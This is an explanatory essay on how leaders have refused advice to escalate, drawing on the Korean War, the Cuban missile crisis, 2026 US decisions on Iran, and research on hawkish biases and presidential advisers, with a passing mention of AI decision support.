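# How leaders have refused advice to escalate: institutions in past crises and the place of AI decision support

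## What does it take for a leader to refuse advice to escalate?

On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and military advisers pressed President John F. Kennedy to bomb at least the site that had fired. Kennedy did not retaliate, as the sociologist Glaeser recounts in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025).

Bombing the site would have been an escalation, meaning a step that widens a conflict, uses more force or raises the readiness to use it. Hawkish advice is advice to take such a step, whoever gives it and whether or not it is right. In the Korean War in 1950–51, over Cuba in 1962 and during the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, leaders or officers had such advice, or their own reasons to escalate, but held back at the now-famous moments. Part of the explanation may be restraining features, meaning the rules, offices and procedures that make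 hawkish advice easier to refuse. Armed forces now also use AI decision support (software that uses AI to sort information, assess a situation or suggest options to a human who decides), which enters the same chain of offices and procedures.

Three restraints appear most often in accounts of these crises: civilian control, dissent channels and time buffers. Civilian control means that elected or appointed civilians, not officers, decide on the use of force. Civilian control of nuclear weapons can take the form of custody, or physical possession, which lets a government keep the weapons apart from the forces that would use them. A dissent channel is a recognised route for an official to send disagreement past immediate superiors. Some organisations also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured view, whatever he or she believes. A time buffer is an interval, built in or created,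 between a warning or proposal and the deadline for a decision.

### Who advises an American president

The secretary of state, who heads US diplomacy, and the secretary of defense, who heads the Pentagon, are both civilians and members of the National Security Council (NSC). Congress created the council in 1947 to advise the president and coordinate domestic, foreign and military policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. Before the Second World War, presidents relied on informal arrangements, the Belfer Center at Harvard notes. Federal law now caps the council's policy staff at 200. The national security adviser runs that staff and normally carries the departments' competing views to the president. Marco Rubio does this job while also serving as secretary of state. *All eyes are on Rubio as he navigates the world in 2 critical roles* (Ordoñez,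 2026) reported that he is the first person to hold both posts at once since Henry Kissinger. *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* (Curtis, 2026) reported in September that his appointment as adviser had become official. When the same man leads both the State Department and the council's staff, there is one fewer place for a disagreement between them to surface.

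The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services and their chairman, advise the president as a body. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), the body has eight members, and the chairman is the principal military adviser to the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defense. Under the Code, the chairman also prepares plans for the use of force, but is subject to the "authority, direction, and control" of the president and the secretary.

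A president can largely work around all this. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on ExComm, a group of advisers he convened. Early in 2026, Donald Trump left deliberations on Iran to a small circle, according to Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* (2026).

### From warning to order

A decision to use force passes through roughly five stages. Information arrives, advisers frame it, staffs draw up options, the leader chooses, and forces carry out the order. The Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of 28 April 2011, when Barack Obama reviewed intelligence that Osama bin Laden might be hiding in a compound in Pakistan. Obama assembled the National Security Council to help him decide whether to raid the compound, strike it from a distance, or hold off because the intelligence was uncertain. In practice, leaders often go back to an earlier stage when new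 facts come in.

The information stage determines how much time is left for the later stages. In October 1962 Ray Cline of the CIA told Kennedy and the NSC that no U-2 had photographed Cuba between 29 August and 14 October. *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) attributes the gap to bad weather and a wish to avoid activating Cuba's anti-aircraft missiles. By the time a U-2 photographed the nuclear missiles, the first of them were ready for combat, and crews needed only a few days to fit the warheads. The effort to avoid a clash over the anti-aircraft missiles had left Kennedy with less warning of a much larger one.

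The next step is to frame the problem, and this is where dissent begins to matter. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the Soviet missiles barely changed the military balance and told colleagues, "This is a domestic political problem." The Joint Chiefs disagreed with his assessment. An adviser who accepts McNamara's description will look for a different kind of answer than one who sees a sudden military threat.

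Under US law, a member of the Joint Chiefs who disagrees with the chairman can submit an objection to him, and the chairman must present it to the president at the same time as his own advice. Members may also advise the president directly after informing the secretary of defense and the chairman. The statute requires the chairman to ensure that objections do not unduly delay his own advice, so Congress evidently recognized that dissent can cause delay. Regional commanders have no equivalent right under the statute; the chairman consults them "as necessary".

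A warning can also reach decision-makers without changing their decision. *When Warning Loses to Permission*, a Just Security essay on the 2026 Iran war, argues from the public record that US intelligence agencies assessed Iran's capabilities and warned of the regional risks. By this account, the failure came later, among people who had the warning and went ahead.

A leader's options depend on who is assigned to write them. On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers agreed that a Pentagon team would study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion, while Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his officials would study how to act against the missiles without surprising allies and losing their support, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. Military options start with an advantage because the chairman of the Joint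 Chiefs of Staff has a standing duty to plan for them, whereas someone has to work out an alternative, often in days.

In Washington, policy work usually passes through committees at the working, deputy and cabinet levels, and officials can object at each one. A White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) described how the administration skipped this process when Trump called for an end to sanctions on Syria: "Here's what the president wants, get it done." That decision was conciliatory, but the same shortcut would work just as well for an air strike. Officials who first hear of a decision when they have to carry it out have missed the stage at which it is easiest to object.

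Civilian control gives a leader the authority to say no to a general but no reason to do so, and an elected leader may have his own reasons to escalate. President Kennedy and his brother Robert agreed in private that Congress would have impeached the president if he had done nothing about the missiles. Civilian control also applies to how a decision is carried out, which is harder to control than the decision itself. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 had orders not to fire without confirmation from their commander in Cuba. He was ill, they could not reach him, and his deputies acted alone. Glaeser distinguishes the authority to fire a weapon from the ability to fire it. Custody arrangements control the ability, which commanders often have to hand over long before anyone authorises the weapon's use.

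Time affects every stage, and both sides in an argument over war try to use it to support their case. In 1962 the US military needed about a week before it could bomb Cuba on the planned scale and another week before it could invade, which gave diplomacy a limited time to work. ExComm had dismissed purely diplomatic answers partly because they would let the Soviets finish their missile sites. The White House faced the same dispute in February 2026. Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner told him that his leverage over Iran would grow every day, while Senator Lindsey Graham and other advocates of a strike feared that delay would cost momentum and end in a bad deal.

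### Overruling, restraining, declining

People describe three different situations as restraint. In one, a leader overrules advisers who want force, as Kennedy did after a U-2 was shot down over Cuba. The leader needs authority over the military and, usually, some time and at least one respectable alternative.

In another case, advisers restrained a leader. In July 2026, after two weeks of American strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Trump was leaning towards a return to major combat operations against Iran. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, recommended stopping the bombing because it had reached the limit of its effectiveness, according to two sources in Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned privately that air defence interceptors were running short.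 On 24 July Trump looked at a new strike plan for the day and ordered the military to hold fire. The caution came from military officers, and it mattered whether their advice could reach the president. Cooper objected to continuing the existing campaign, but he named a return to major combat as a possible next step.

Sometimes an officer declines to act. Hours after the U-2 was shot down, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine, B-59, with practice depth charges, and its exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The chief of staff of the submarine group, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Glaeser also relays a story that an American missile crew on Okinawa received a launch order the same day. The local commander doubted the order because it did not fit the current state of alert, and asked for confirmation. No document has yet been found to support that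 account.

No civilian was within reach of B-59, and Moscow could not communicate with it while it was submerged, so whatever prevented a torpedo launch was on board. We can therefore learn little from such cases about how to help a president refuse advice. The independence of subordinates can also lead to escalation. It let one Soviet officer stop a torpedo, but a few hours earlier it had let others shoot down a plane against orders. A reform that enforces stricter obedience removes both possibilities.

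### Why the famous refusals are weak evidence

Historians study these episodes because they ended well. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) uses an example from economics to show how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead researchers. Scholars had concluded that repressing labour helps growth because governments had kept labour weak in a handful of fast-growing economies, among them South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. When she added slow-growing countries from the rest of the developing world, where governments had repressed labour just as often, the figure fell to 7%, and more repression went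 with slightly slower growth.

Studying only leaders who refused to escalate can't show why they refused. Kennedy had divided advisers and almost two weeks to resolve the Cuban missile crisis, but if leaders who went to war also had both, neither explains his refusal. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a paper on this selection bias in qualitative research, adds that scholars who argue about the bias often disagree over what the outcome is. Kennedy's naval "quarantine" of Cuba, for example, was itself an escalation, and on 24 October US forces went to an alert level one step short of general nuclear war. The crisis therefore counts as a success if the outcome is "no war", but as a mixed result if it is "no escalation".

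Institutions may deserve less credit than they seem to for avoiding nuclear war, either because luck prevented it or because the danger was always small. Researchers disagree about how close the world came. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns against overconfidence that governments can manage nuclear crises. Lebow et al. (2023), in *Facing Nuclear War*, argue from counterfactual analysis that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than most people assume. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, however, points out that no state has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, through many crises and even wars that involved nuclear powers.

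Temperament is the other rival explanation, since a cautious president might have refused under almost any arrangement of committees. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* makes the related point that leaders of personalistic regimes, who face fewer institutional limits, have more freedom to act on overconfidence and other biases. The effects of character and institutions are therefore hard to separate by looking at a single good decision, and it helps to compare it with a bad one by the same leader. Eighteen months before the missile crisis, Kennedy had let the CIA's force of 1,200 Cuban exiles land at the Bay of Pigs, where the invasion collapsed. His temperament had presumably not changed much by the missile crisis, though he may well have learned from the failure. Glaeser doubts even Kennedy's restraint in the missile crisis, and thinks it more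 likely than not that he would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not backed down.

Leaders can also be wrong to refuse advice to escalate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon suspect that common mental biases make hawks more persuasive than they deserve to be, but they concede in *Hawkish Biases* (2009) that Europe in the 1930s needed to be more suspicious of Hitler. An institution that blocked all hawkish advice would have served Britain and France badly then. A good institutional restraint leaves leaders able either to refuse advice to escalate or to act on it.

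The best available remedy is comparison with failures, and the Iran decisions of 2026 allow an unusually close comparison. In February, Caine had already been warning Trump that a campaign could become a prolonged conflict, according to two of Axios' sources, although another source and a senior official denied that he was sceptical. Vice President JD Vance raised similar concerns. Trump rejected the reports about Caine and said that Washington would "easily" win (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026, *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks*). The war went ahead, but in July, with Caine still chairman, Trump paused.

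One difference is Cooper's access. In February he had not attended Trump's meetings on Iran and had not spoken to him since the crisis began in early January; in July his recommendation went to the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs and the White House. The military situation had also changed. By July American forces had hit most of their chosen targets around the strait and interceptors were scarce, so the case for more bombing was weaker. We cannot tell which difference mattered more from two decisions known largely through anonymous sources. But they do show that having a chairman who voices caution directly to the president is not enough to prevent escalation, because Trump had one both times.

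## Does the advice leaders receive lean towards force?

Gen. Dan Caine reportedly urged caution over Iran in both February and July 2026, while a civilian senator, Lindsey Graham, wanted a strike. People usually expect generals to favour force and civilians to restrain them. Some psychologists argue more broadly that advice on war leans towards force, whoever gives it, because of the way people think. If they are right, a leader who follows the majority of advisers will escalate too often. If only certain advisers lean that way, the leader's choice of advisers matters a great deal.

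### Why psychology might favour hawks

A cognitive bias is a predictable error in how people interpret information or make decisions. Psychologists have documented many, mostly in situations unrelated to war. In *Why Hawks Win*, a 2007 article in the magazine Foreign Policy, Kahneman and Renshon listed biases from forty years of research and found that every one on their list favoured hawks by making wars more likely to begin or harder to end. Two years later they qualified this slightly, writing that the biases favoured hawkish decisions "almost without exception".

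One of these biases leads people to read intent into acts that circumstances explain. In Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War*, Renshon describes a 1960s experiment in which researchers required some students to give speeches supporting Fidel Castro and others to give speeches against him. The audience knew that the speakers had not chosen their sides, but overwhelmingly rated the pro-Castro speakers as more left-wing. The bias is stronger when an act causes harm. In Simon's *Research overturns belief that groups reach more balanced, less hawkish decisions* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compares a stranger who brushes past us, whom we ignore, with one who slams into us, whom we assume meant it. The most damaging incidents in a crisis therefore tend to look the most deliberate. The Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba lacked the confirmation that their orders required,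 but to officials in Washington the attack could easily look like Moscow's decision.

People also overestimate how much of their own thinking others can see. A government that means no harm may so see little need to say so, leaving its adversary to guess its intentions. *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, an economist's review of their 2009 chapter, quotes their example of negotiators who overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences.

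Reactive devaluation is the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it. In one experiment, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli-written peace plan lower when the experimenters attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's own government. The bias also appeared within Israeli politics, where Jewish hawks saw a proposal as bad for the country when it was attributed to the dovish Rabin government. In a crisis, advisers with this bias may reject an acceptable settlement because of who proposed it.

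Another bias is to gamble rather than accept a certain loss. Suppose people must choose between losing $890 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing. Most choose the gamble, although it costs $900 on average. Renshon saw the same choice in the debate over Iraq at the time, where withdrawing meant admitting defeat and sending more troops kept some hope of victory. By his figures, a loss also weighs about two and a half times as much as an equal gain, so if two rivals each scrap 100 missiles, both can feel cheated.

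Kahneman and Renshon add overconfidence to these. In a wargame they cite, paid players from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, ranked themselves against the other players, then chose over six rounds whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Players generally overestimated their chances, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to overestimate them.

Doves may have the same biases. According to Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win*, the journalist Matthew Continetti replied that hawks take an adversary's hostility at face value and doves do the same with its docility. The economist made a similar complaint in the review, that Kahneman and Renshon should have asked whether each bias on their list could also help doves.

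This seems right for at least some of the listed biases. People tend to gamble when they think they are losing and to avoid gambles when they think they are ahead, so a leader who is content with things as they are has a psychological reason to stay out of a war. It is harder to find a counterpart to reactive devaluation that favours peace, since governments rarely overrate an offer because an enemy made it. Renshon doesn't regard biases as the main explanation for war, and thinks beliefs, ideology and material constraints also play an important part. The laboratory results also don't show how far a real cabinet would lean towards force.

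### Do groups correct the bias?

Leaders rarely decide alone, and a group can judge better than one person if its members' errors are random. When a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, for example, the high guesses and the low ones largely cancel out. If everyone errs in the same direction, the group will do no better than one person unless discussion exposes the error.

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large online experiments comparing hawkish biases in groups and individuals. They tested the tendency to see harm as intentional, reactive devaluation (valuing an offer less because an adversary made it), and risk-taking to avoid a loss. Neither groups with a hierarchy nor groups of equals were significantly less biased than people who decided alone. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more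 likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told Simon that groups may be more willing than individuals to take risks to avoid a loss.

Discussion alone did not remove these biases in the experiments, which were a fair test of whether it would. The experiments are weaker evidence about a meeting of a president's advisers, who know the subject, are accountable for the result and have often argued with each other for years. A hierarchy in an online task also carries little of a president's authority. These differences could make the biases weaker or stronger among real advisers, because an official with a career at stake may correct a colleague or keep quiet.

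Warning people about a bias has mixed results too. Renshon describes a negotiation exercise at Harvard Business School in which a group that had learned about overconfidence showed less of it and did much better than a group that had not. But in another experiment, people who became more aware of the tendency to read intent into behaviour showed more of it. Organisations have tried stronger remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate.

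### What American presidents heard

Records of real meetings can show what advisers said when the stakes were high. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues assembled records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Of these, 791 were formal sessions of the National Security Council and 1,894 were informal. The team photographed more than half a million pages in archives and collected further records from the government's published series. They left out meetings with foreign leaders and meetings the president did not attend. They estimate that they have records of 81% of the council's meetings in the period.

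*Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a 2023 preprint by Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, covers presidents unevenly, with 889 meetings under Dwight Eisenhower but only 48 under Jimmy Carter and 83 under Ronald Reagan, many of whose records remain classified. The results therefore describe Eisenhower's unusually formal system more than any other president's.

The records contain 1,134 speakers, most of whom never answered a questionnaire about war. To estimate how hawkish each one was, the researchers used surveys of American foreign policy elites from the Cold War. Fifteen questions asked, for example, whether the United States should use force to contain communism and whether its effort in Vietnam had been too limited. The surveys also recorded each respondent's background. A statistical model learned which backgrounds went with hawkish answers, and the researchers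 applied it to the biographies of the people in the meetings. It took account of:

- gender, decade of birth and education
- military, combat and diplomatic experience
- whether the person was a serving officer or diplomat
- political party, with an adjustment for senior officials because Democrats became more dovish and Republicans more hawkish over the period

The result is a score between 0 and 1, averaged over 1,000 runs of the model on resampled survey data. For 1954, Eisenhower scores 0.384; his secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, 0.601; and Adm. Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, 0.721. This method avoids inferring that people were hawks from the advice it is supposed to explain, but it gives two officials with the same background, party and period the same score, whatever they believed.

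In a sample of 258 meetings, about one in three of the president's contributions asked someone else for information, ideas or recommendations. Advisers disagreed with another participant in 15% of their contributions, and presidents did so in 10% of theirs. There was some recorded debate in 64% of the meetings. According to the preprint, dissent came more often from advisers whose hawkishness differed substantially from the president's, so at least some of the disagreement was between more and less hawkish participants.

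Hawks and doves also talked about different things. The researchers counted how often each adviser used words such as "negotiate", "summit" and "treaty". The expected share of such words was 0.33 percentage points lower for the most hawkish speaker in an administration than for the least hawkish, a difference equal to about 73% of the average share. Hawks spoke more about threats and violence. An adviser can therefore tilt a discussion by choosing which facts to bring up, even without recommending anything.

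To study recommendations, coders read 18,836 contributions from 425 meetings and marked those that called for coercive force against an adversary or conflict with one. People at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to make such a recommendation than people at the 20th. This means that if the less hawkish group made ten such recommendations, the more hawkish group would make about 17 in the same number of contributions.

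Jost and colleagues also don't show that the advice as a whole leaned towards force, because they compare hawks with doves and have no neutral adviser to measure both against. They do show that the advice depended heavily on who gave it, so a leader can change it by changing who speaks.

### Did the advice change decisions?

The researchers found 950 decisions about adversaries in the records and classed 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative. Conflictual decisions ranged from threats to the use of force, and could include an increase in military spending. Every president made more conflictual decisions than cooperative ones except Gerald Ford, who made 20 conflictual and 36 cooperative decisions. The totals lean towards conflict partly because the study counted only decisions about adversaries. This leaves out cooperation with allies and neutral countries, which made up most American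 cooperation during the Cold War.

Meetings in which hawks spoke more produced more conflictual decisions. The team weighted each adviser's score by their share of the contributions and held other factors constant. The expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting tripled, from 0.14 with the most dovish advice in the data to 0.42 with the most hawkish. Few presidents would ever switch from one extreme to the other, and replacing one adviser would normally have a much smaller effect.

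The president's estimated hawkishness made almost no difference, with corresponding figures of 0.26 and 0.28. This doesn't show that presidents don't matter, because there were only eight of them and one unusual case can hide a real effect. The scores also come from biographies that contain little about how a particular president handled a crisis.

Presidents choose their advisers, however, so a hawkish president might hire hawks and then follow advice he already agreed with. To test this, the researchers compared meetings under the same president, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between presidents. The link between hawkish advice and conflictual decisions was about as strong as before. Advisers' hawkishness also varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which is not what we would expect if presidents hired people like themselves. For the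 preprint, the researchers also compared appointees to senior posts with candidates whom presidents had considered and passed over. The appointees were not systematically closer to the president in hawkishness.

A president could still call in hawkish advisers on days when he was already inclined to act. To allow for this, the team controlled for the subject under discussion, recent challenges to the United States and the number of participants from each department. In a separate test that covered 501 months and ignored the meetings, they found that the country entered more militarised disputes when the council's senior members were more hawkish. The main result also held when they looked only at international crises, and for both experienced and inexperienced presidents.

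This is good evidence that advisers influence decisions, but it is not an experiment. A president who expects a confrontation can appoint a tougher secretary of defense halfway through a term, and controls cannot fully rule that out. The link could also be weaker elsewhere. According to the preprint, the argument may not apply where a leader can punish advisers for disagreeing, as in many personal dictatorships, or where institutions keep advisers away from the leader.

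### Are generals the hawks?

In this research, chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally score as more hawkish than secretaries of state. But the scores are based partly on military service, including whether someone was a serving officer. The difference therefore mostly reflects the more hawkish answers that officers, and people with similar backgrounds, gave in the Cold War surveys. It doesn't independently measure what chairmen told presidents. Scores also vary a good deal within each office. Alexander Haig, a secretary of state who had been an army general, scores as much more hawkish than Cyrus Vance, who held the same office.

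The analysis also includes the number of participants from each institution at each meeting, which provides a rougher test. With hawkishness held constant, extra military participants made no clear difference to the number of conflictual decisions, but they shifted the balance between conflictual and cooperative decisions towards conflict. Extra participants from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were associated with more conflict on both measures. These results are weak evidence, because a meeting's subject helps determine who attends and the hawkishness score already captures part of any military effect.

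In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Richard Betts separated advice about whether to enter a conflict from advice about how much force to use once in it. He found that American military leaders were divided about entering conflicts much as civilians were, and were often no keener to do so. Once in a conflict, they tended to want more force than civilians did, sooner and with fewer limits. He also found that their advice had the most influence when they opposed using force. A president finds it politically awkward to start a war that his generals have advised against.

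Later survey work fits this division. In *Choosing Your Battles* (2004), Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi compared the views of American officers with those of civilian elites. Officers were less willing than civilians without military service to use force for purposes such as humanitarian intervention, but wanted fewer restrictions on how to fight. Feaver and Gelpi also studied American conflicts from 1816 to 1992. The United States started fewer disputes when more of its political leaders were veterans, but used more force in the ones it started.

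*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Todd Sechser, 2004) found that states with weak civilian control over the military were more likely to initiate the use of force. This is compatible with Betts's finding, although it appears to contradict it. Betts studied officers who had to persuade a civilian president, whereas Sechser's comparison includes countries where officers held power themselves or could defy those who did. Officers may be cautious when they need a president's approval but aggressive when they don't. Countries with weak civilian control also differ in other ways that make conflict more likely, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of officers' own preferences.

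Betts's distinction is probably the more useful one for a leader in a crisis. It suggests that a military that is cautious before a war may not be cautious during it. This is only a tendency, and Adm. Brad Cooper's advice in July 2026 to stop bombing Iran was an exception.

### When the hawks are right

Generals can also be too cautious. A critic in American Heritage pointed out that British and French generals underestimated their chances against Hitler between 1936 and 1939, and that statesmen were very eager to listen to them. The critic thought Kahneman and Renshon had conceded this too briefly, given how many people died as a result. The case counts against the assumptions that soldiers favour force and that cautious advice is right.

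Kahneman and Renshon accept in *Why Hawks Win* that there are strong arguments for a deliberate hawkish bias. If wrongly trusting a dangerous adversary could end a country's independence, while wrongly doubting an honest one means missing an agreement, it makes sense to demand strong evidence before trusting. An adviser who discounts an enemy's offer may be following that rule or may simply be biased, and the advice will sound the same either way. Experimenters can detect bias in the laboratory because they know who wrote the peace plan and what the gamble is worth, but advisers in a crisis have no known answer to check their judgement against.

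Opinio Juris reports that the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued against hawks on the grounds that most decisions to go to war were mistakes for at least one side. His examples were Slobodan Milošević over Kosovo and Saddam Hussein in the first Gulf War. This is a reasonable warning to anyone about to start a war, but a list of wars leaves out the times when a government gave way and later regretted it, and the times when a threat of force worked and no war followed.

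The research on meetings does not settle the matter either. Jost and colleagues classed decisions as conflictual or cooperative, but did not judge whether they were wise. They also counted only decisions that the president approved and whose consequences an outsider could plausibly observe. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba meets both conditions and is in their data. A proposal that a president turns down often will not meet them, so their data are more useful for studying when hawkish advice succeeded than how leaders refused it.

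## How did Truman keep the Korean War from widening in 1950 and 1951?

Gen. Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, asked Washington in writing to carry the war into China. President Harry Truman's government refused, and Truman eventually dismissed him. Orders, minutes and Senate testimony record the refusal almost day by day. They also cover the autumn of 1950, when Truman and the same advisers let MacArthur advance towards the Chinese border and into a much larger war.

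### The advance nobody stopped

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. In August Truman sent an envoy, Averell Harriman, to MacArthur's headquarters in Tokyo to offer what was in effect a bargain. MacArthur was to leave alone Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader who had lost the Chinese civil war and now held only Taiwan. In return Truman would give MacArthur what he wanted if he could. MacArthur wanted to land troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines. The September landing succeeded so well that few people in Washington wanted to challenge MacArthur afterwards.

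UN forces then crossed the 38th parallel, the border between the two Koreas, into the North. Pearlman argues in *Truman and MacArthur* (2006) that Truman's role in these weeks amounted to "de facto abdication". Truman met MacArthur on Wake Island on 15 October, three weeks before congressional elections. He asked MacArthur how likely China or the Soviet Union was to intervene, a question better suited to the CIA and the State Department, and MacArthur answered "very little". When Dean Rusk of the State Department suggested that Chinese intervention "might not be impossible", Truman passed him a note saying that he wanted to leave before he got into trouble.

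The Joint Chiefs of Staff also had doubts. According to their official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998), MacArthur stretched his directive of 27 September to justify advancing to the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. The Chiefs noticed but did not tell the president of their concern. On 6 November MacArthur ordered his aircraft to bomb the Yalu bridges without informing Washington, which objected and then let him do it. Two days later the Chiefs suggested that his mission might have to change, but they left it as it was after he protested.

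Truman had the same legal authority over MacArthur in October 1950 as he did when he dismissed him in April 1951. But in October, nobody with access to the president would press the case against a general who had just won. This was harder for the Chiefs because they were all much junior to MacArthur. Gen. Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, had been a cadet at West Point when MacArthur ran it.

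### China enters the war

On 25 November 1950 Chinese forces attacked in strength and drove the UN armies back. At a National Security Council meeting on 28 November, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Gen. Omar Bradley, warned that more than 200 bombers in Manchuria, the Chinese region across the Yalu, could hit crowded American airfields in Korea and Japan. He said the best defence was to strike the Manchurian bases first, but that the Chiefs did not favour crossing the border, at least until the situation was clearer. The secretary of defense, George Marshall, agreed that the United States should avoid a war with China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson feared that attacking Manchuria would bring in the Soviet Union.

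Truman also told Marshall, his secretary of defense, that every instruction from the Chiefs to MacArthur in Tokyo must now go through Marshall to the president personally. When MacArthur asked to use Chiang's troops in Korea, the draft reply therefore went to Marshall, Acheson and Truman. The final version warned that using those troops might isolate the United States in the UN and extend the fighting to Taiwan.

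Both military and civilian advisers suggested steps that could have widened the war. At a meeting on 3 December, Adm. Forrest Sherman, the head of the navy, wanted to tell China to stop its attack or face war with the United States. Bradley spoke of a blockade and bombing if Washington could not get a ceasefire soon. The next day the civilian secretaries of the army, navy and air force recommended a blockade and preparations to bomb China's lines of communication, though only with UN approval. But Gen. J. Lawton Collins, the head of the army, thought Korea "was not worth a nickel" while the Soviets held the positions around it.

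Truman himself caused the worst alarm at a press conference on 30 November, when he said that the United States would use "every weapon that we have" and that it had always had the atomic bomb under active consideration. Some of his answers implied that MacArthur would make the choice. Within hours the White House issued a correction, explaining that only the president could authorise the use of atomic weapons and that nothing had changed.

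The correction was accurate, and MacArthur had no atomic bombs to use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given a civilian Atomic Energy Commission custody of atomic weapons, and only the president could transfer them to the armed forces. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Wellerstein (2025) describes how Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman for custody of the stockpile in July 1948, with the Joint Chiefs' unanimous support. Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women and children, and he rejected the request within two days. In September 1948 he tacitly approved a policy paper that left any decision to use the bomb to the president.

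MacArthur was more hesitant about atomic weapons than his reputation suggests. In July 1950 he told Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered Korea. *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (Dingman, 1988) reports that in early December, after discussing possible targets in China with his staff, MacArthur advised putting off any atomic decision. In late January he refused even to consider a proposal to move the weapons forward to cover a retreat. Custody therefore blocked a general who was not pushing very hard for the bomb at the height of the crisis.

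### What the allies could and could not do

Truman's remarks reached London while the House of Commons was debating foreign policy. The prime minister, Clement Attlee, announced to cheers that he would fly to Washington, and met Truman from 4 to 8 December. He had consulted the French prime minister before leaving, so he came with the backing of America's two main European allies.

Attlee got less than he asked for. Truman promised in private not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but he would not put this in writing, and the final communiqué mentioned only his "desire" to keep the prime minister informed. When the British proposed a committee to direct the war, Bradley said that countries unhappy with American leadership "would be given assistance in withdrawing". Truman added that if Communist aircraft bombed UN troops, "every airfield in sight" would be bombed in return.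 The Americans also rejected Attlee's case for giving China a UN seat.

The talks with Attlee committed Truman's government on record to accepting a peace at the 38th parallel. Attlee was only partly responsible for this, because nobody at the Pentagon meeting on 3 December had objected to a ceasefire on that line. His visit mattered more because it forced the administration to settle its position quickly and defend it to an ally.

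Allied opinion influenced later decisions too. A blockade of China would have needed negotiations with Britain, which traded with China through Hong Kong, and the Chiefs cited this when they put MacArthur off in January. Acheson argued repeatedly that a wider war would leave the United States without allies. Britain could therefore make escalation harder for Washington, but it had no veto, and Truman told Attlee's delegation that the United States would fight on in Korea with or without help.

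### MacArthur's four measures

By late December the Chiefs were planning for a possible evacuation. On 29 December they told MacArthur to defend successive positions down the peninsula, put the safety of his troops first, and accept that "Korea is not the place to fight a major war". He replied the next day with four proposals:

- blockade the Chinese coast
- destroy China's war industry by air and naval bombardment
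- bring Nationalist troops from Taiwan into Korea
- let the Nationalists attack the mainland

MacArthur mainly argued that China had already committed itself fully, so nothing the United States did could provoke it further. He expected the Soviet Union to decide whether to join in based on its own estimate of relative strength, not on what happened to China. If he was right, the limits on the war were causing more deaths without reducing the risk of a wider one. But Washington couldn't test this claim without running the risk he dismissed, and he had just been proved wrong about China, having said in October that it was unlikely to intervene.

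On 9 January the Chiefs told MacArthur that a change of policy was unlikely. They would not send Nationalist troops to Korea. A blockade would have to wait until UN forces had either stabilised their position or left, and would need UN agreement. The government would probably authorise attacks on China only if China attacked American forces outside Korea. MacArthur answered that his command could not both hold Korea and protect Japan, and asked whether the aim was to stay or to leave. Acheson thought MacArthur was writing for posterity, to shift the blame if things went wrong.

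The refusal was less firm than it looked to MacArthur in Tokyo. On 12 January the Chiefs sent Marshall a memorandum of sixteen "tentatively agreed" actions, several of them close to what he wanted. The memorandum called for removing restrictions on Nationalist operations at once, preparing a blockade, and attacking targets in China if the Chinese struck American forces outside Korea. An earlier version by Sherman said that if the UN would not agree, "the time has come for unilateral action".

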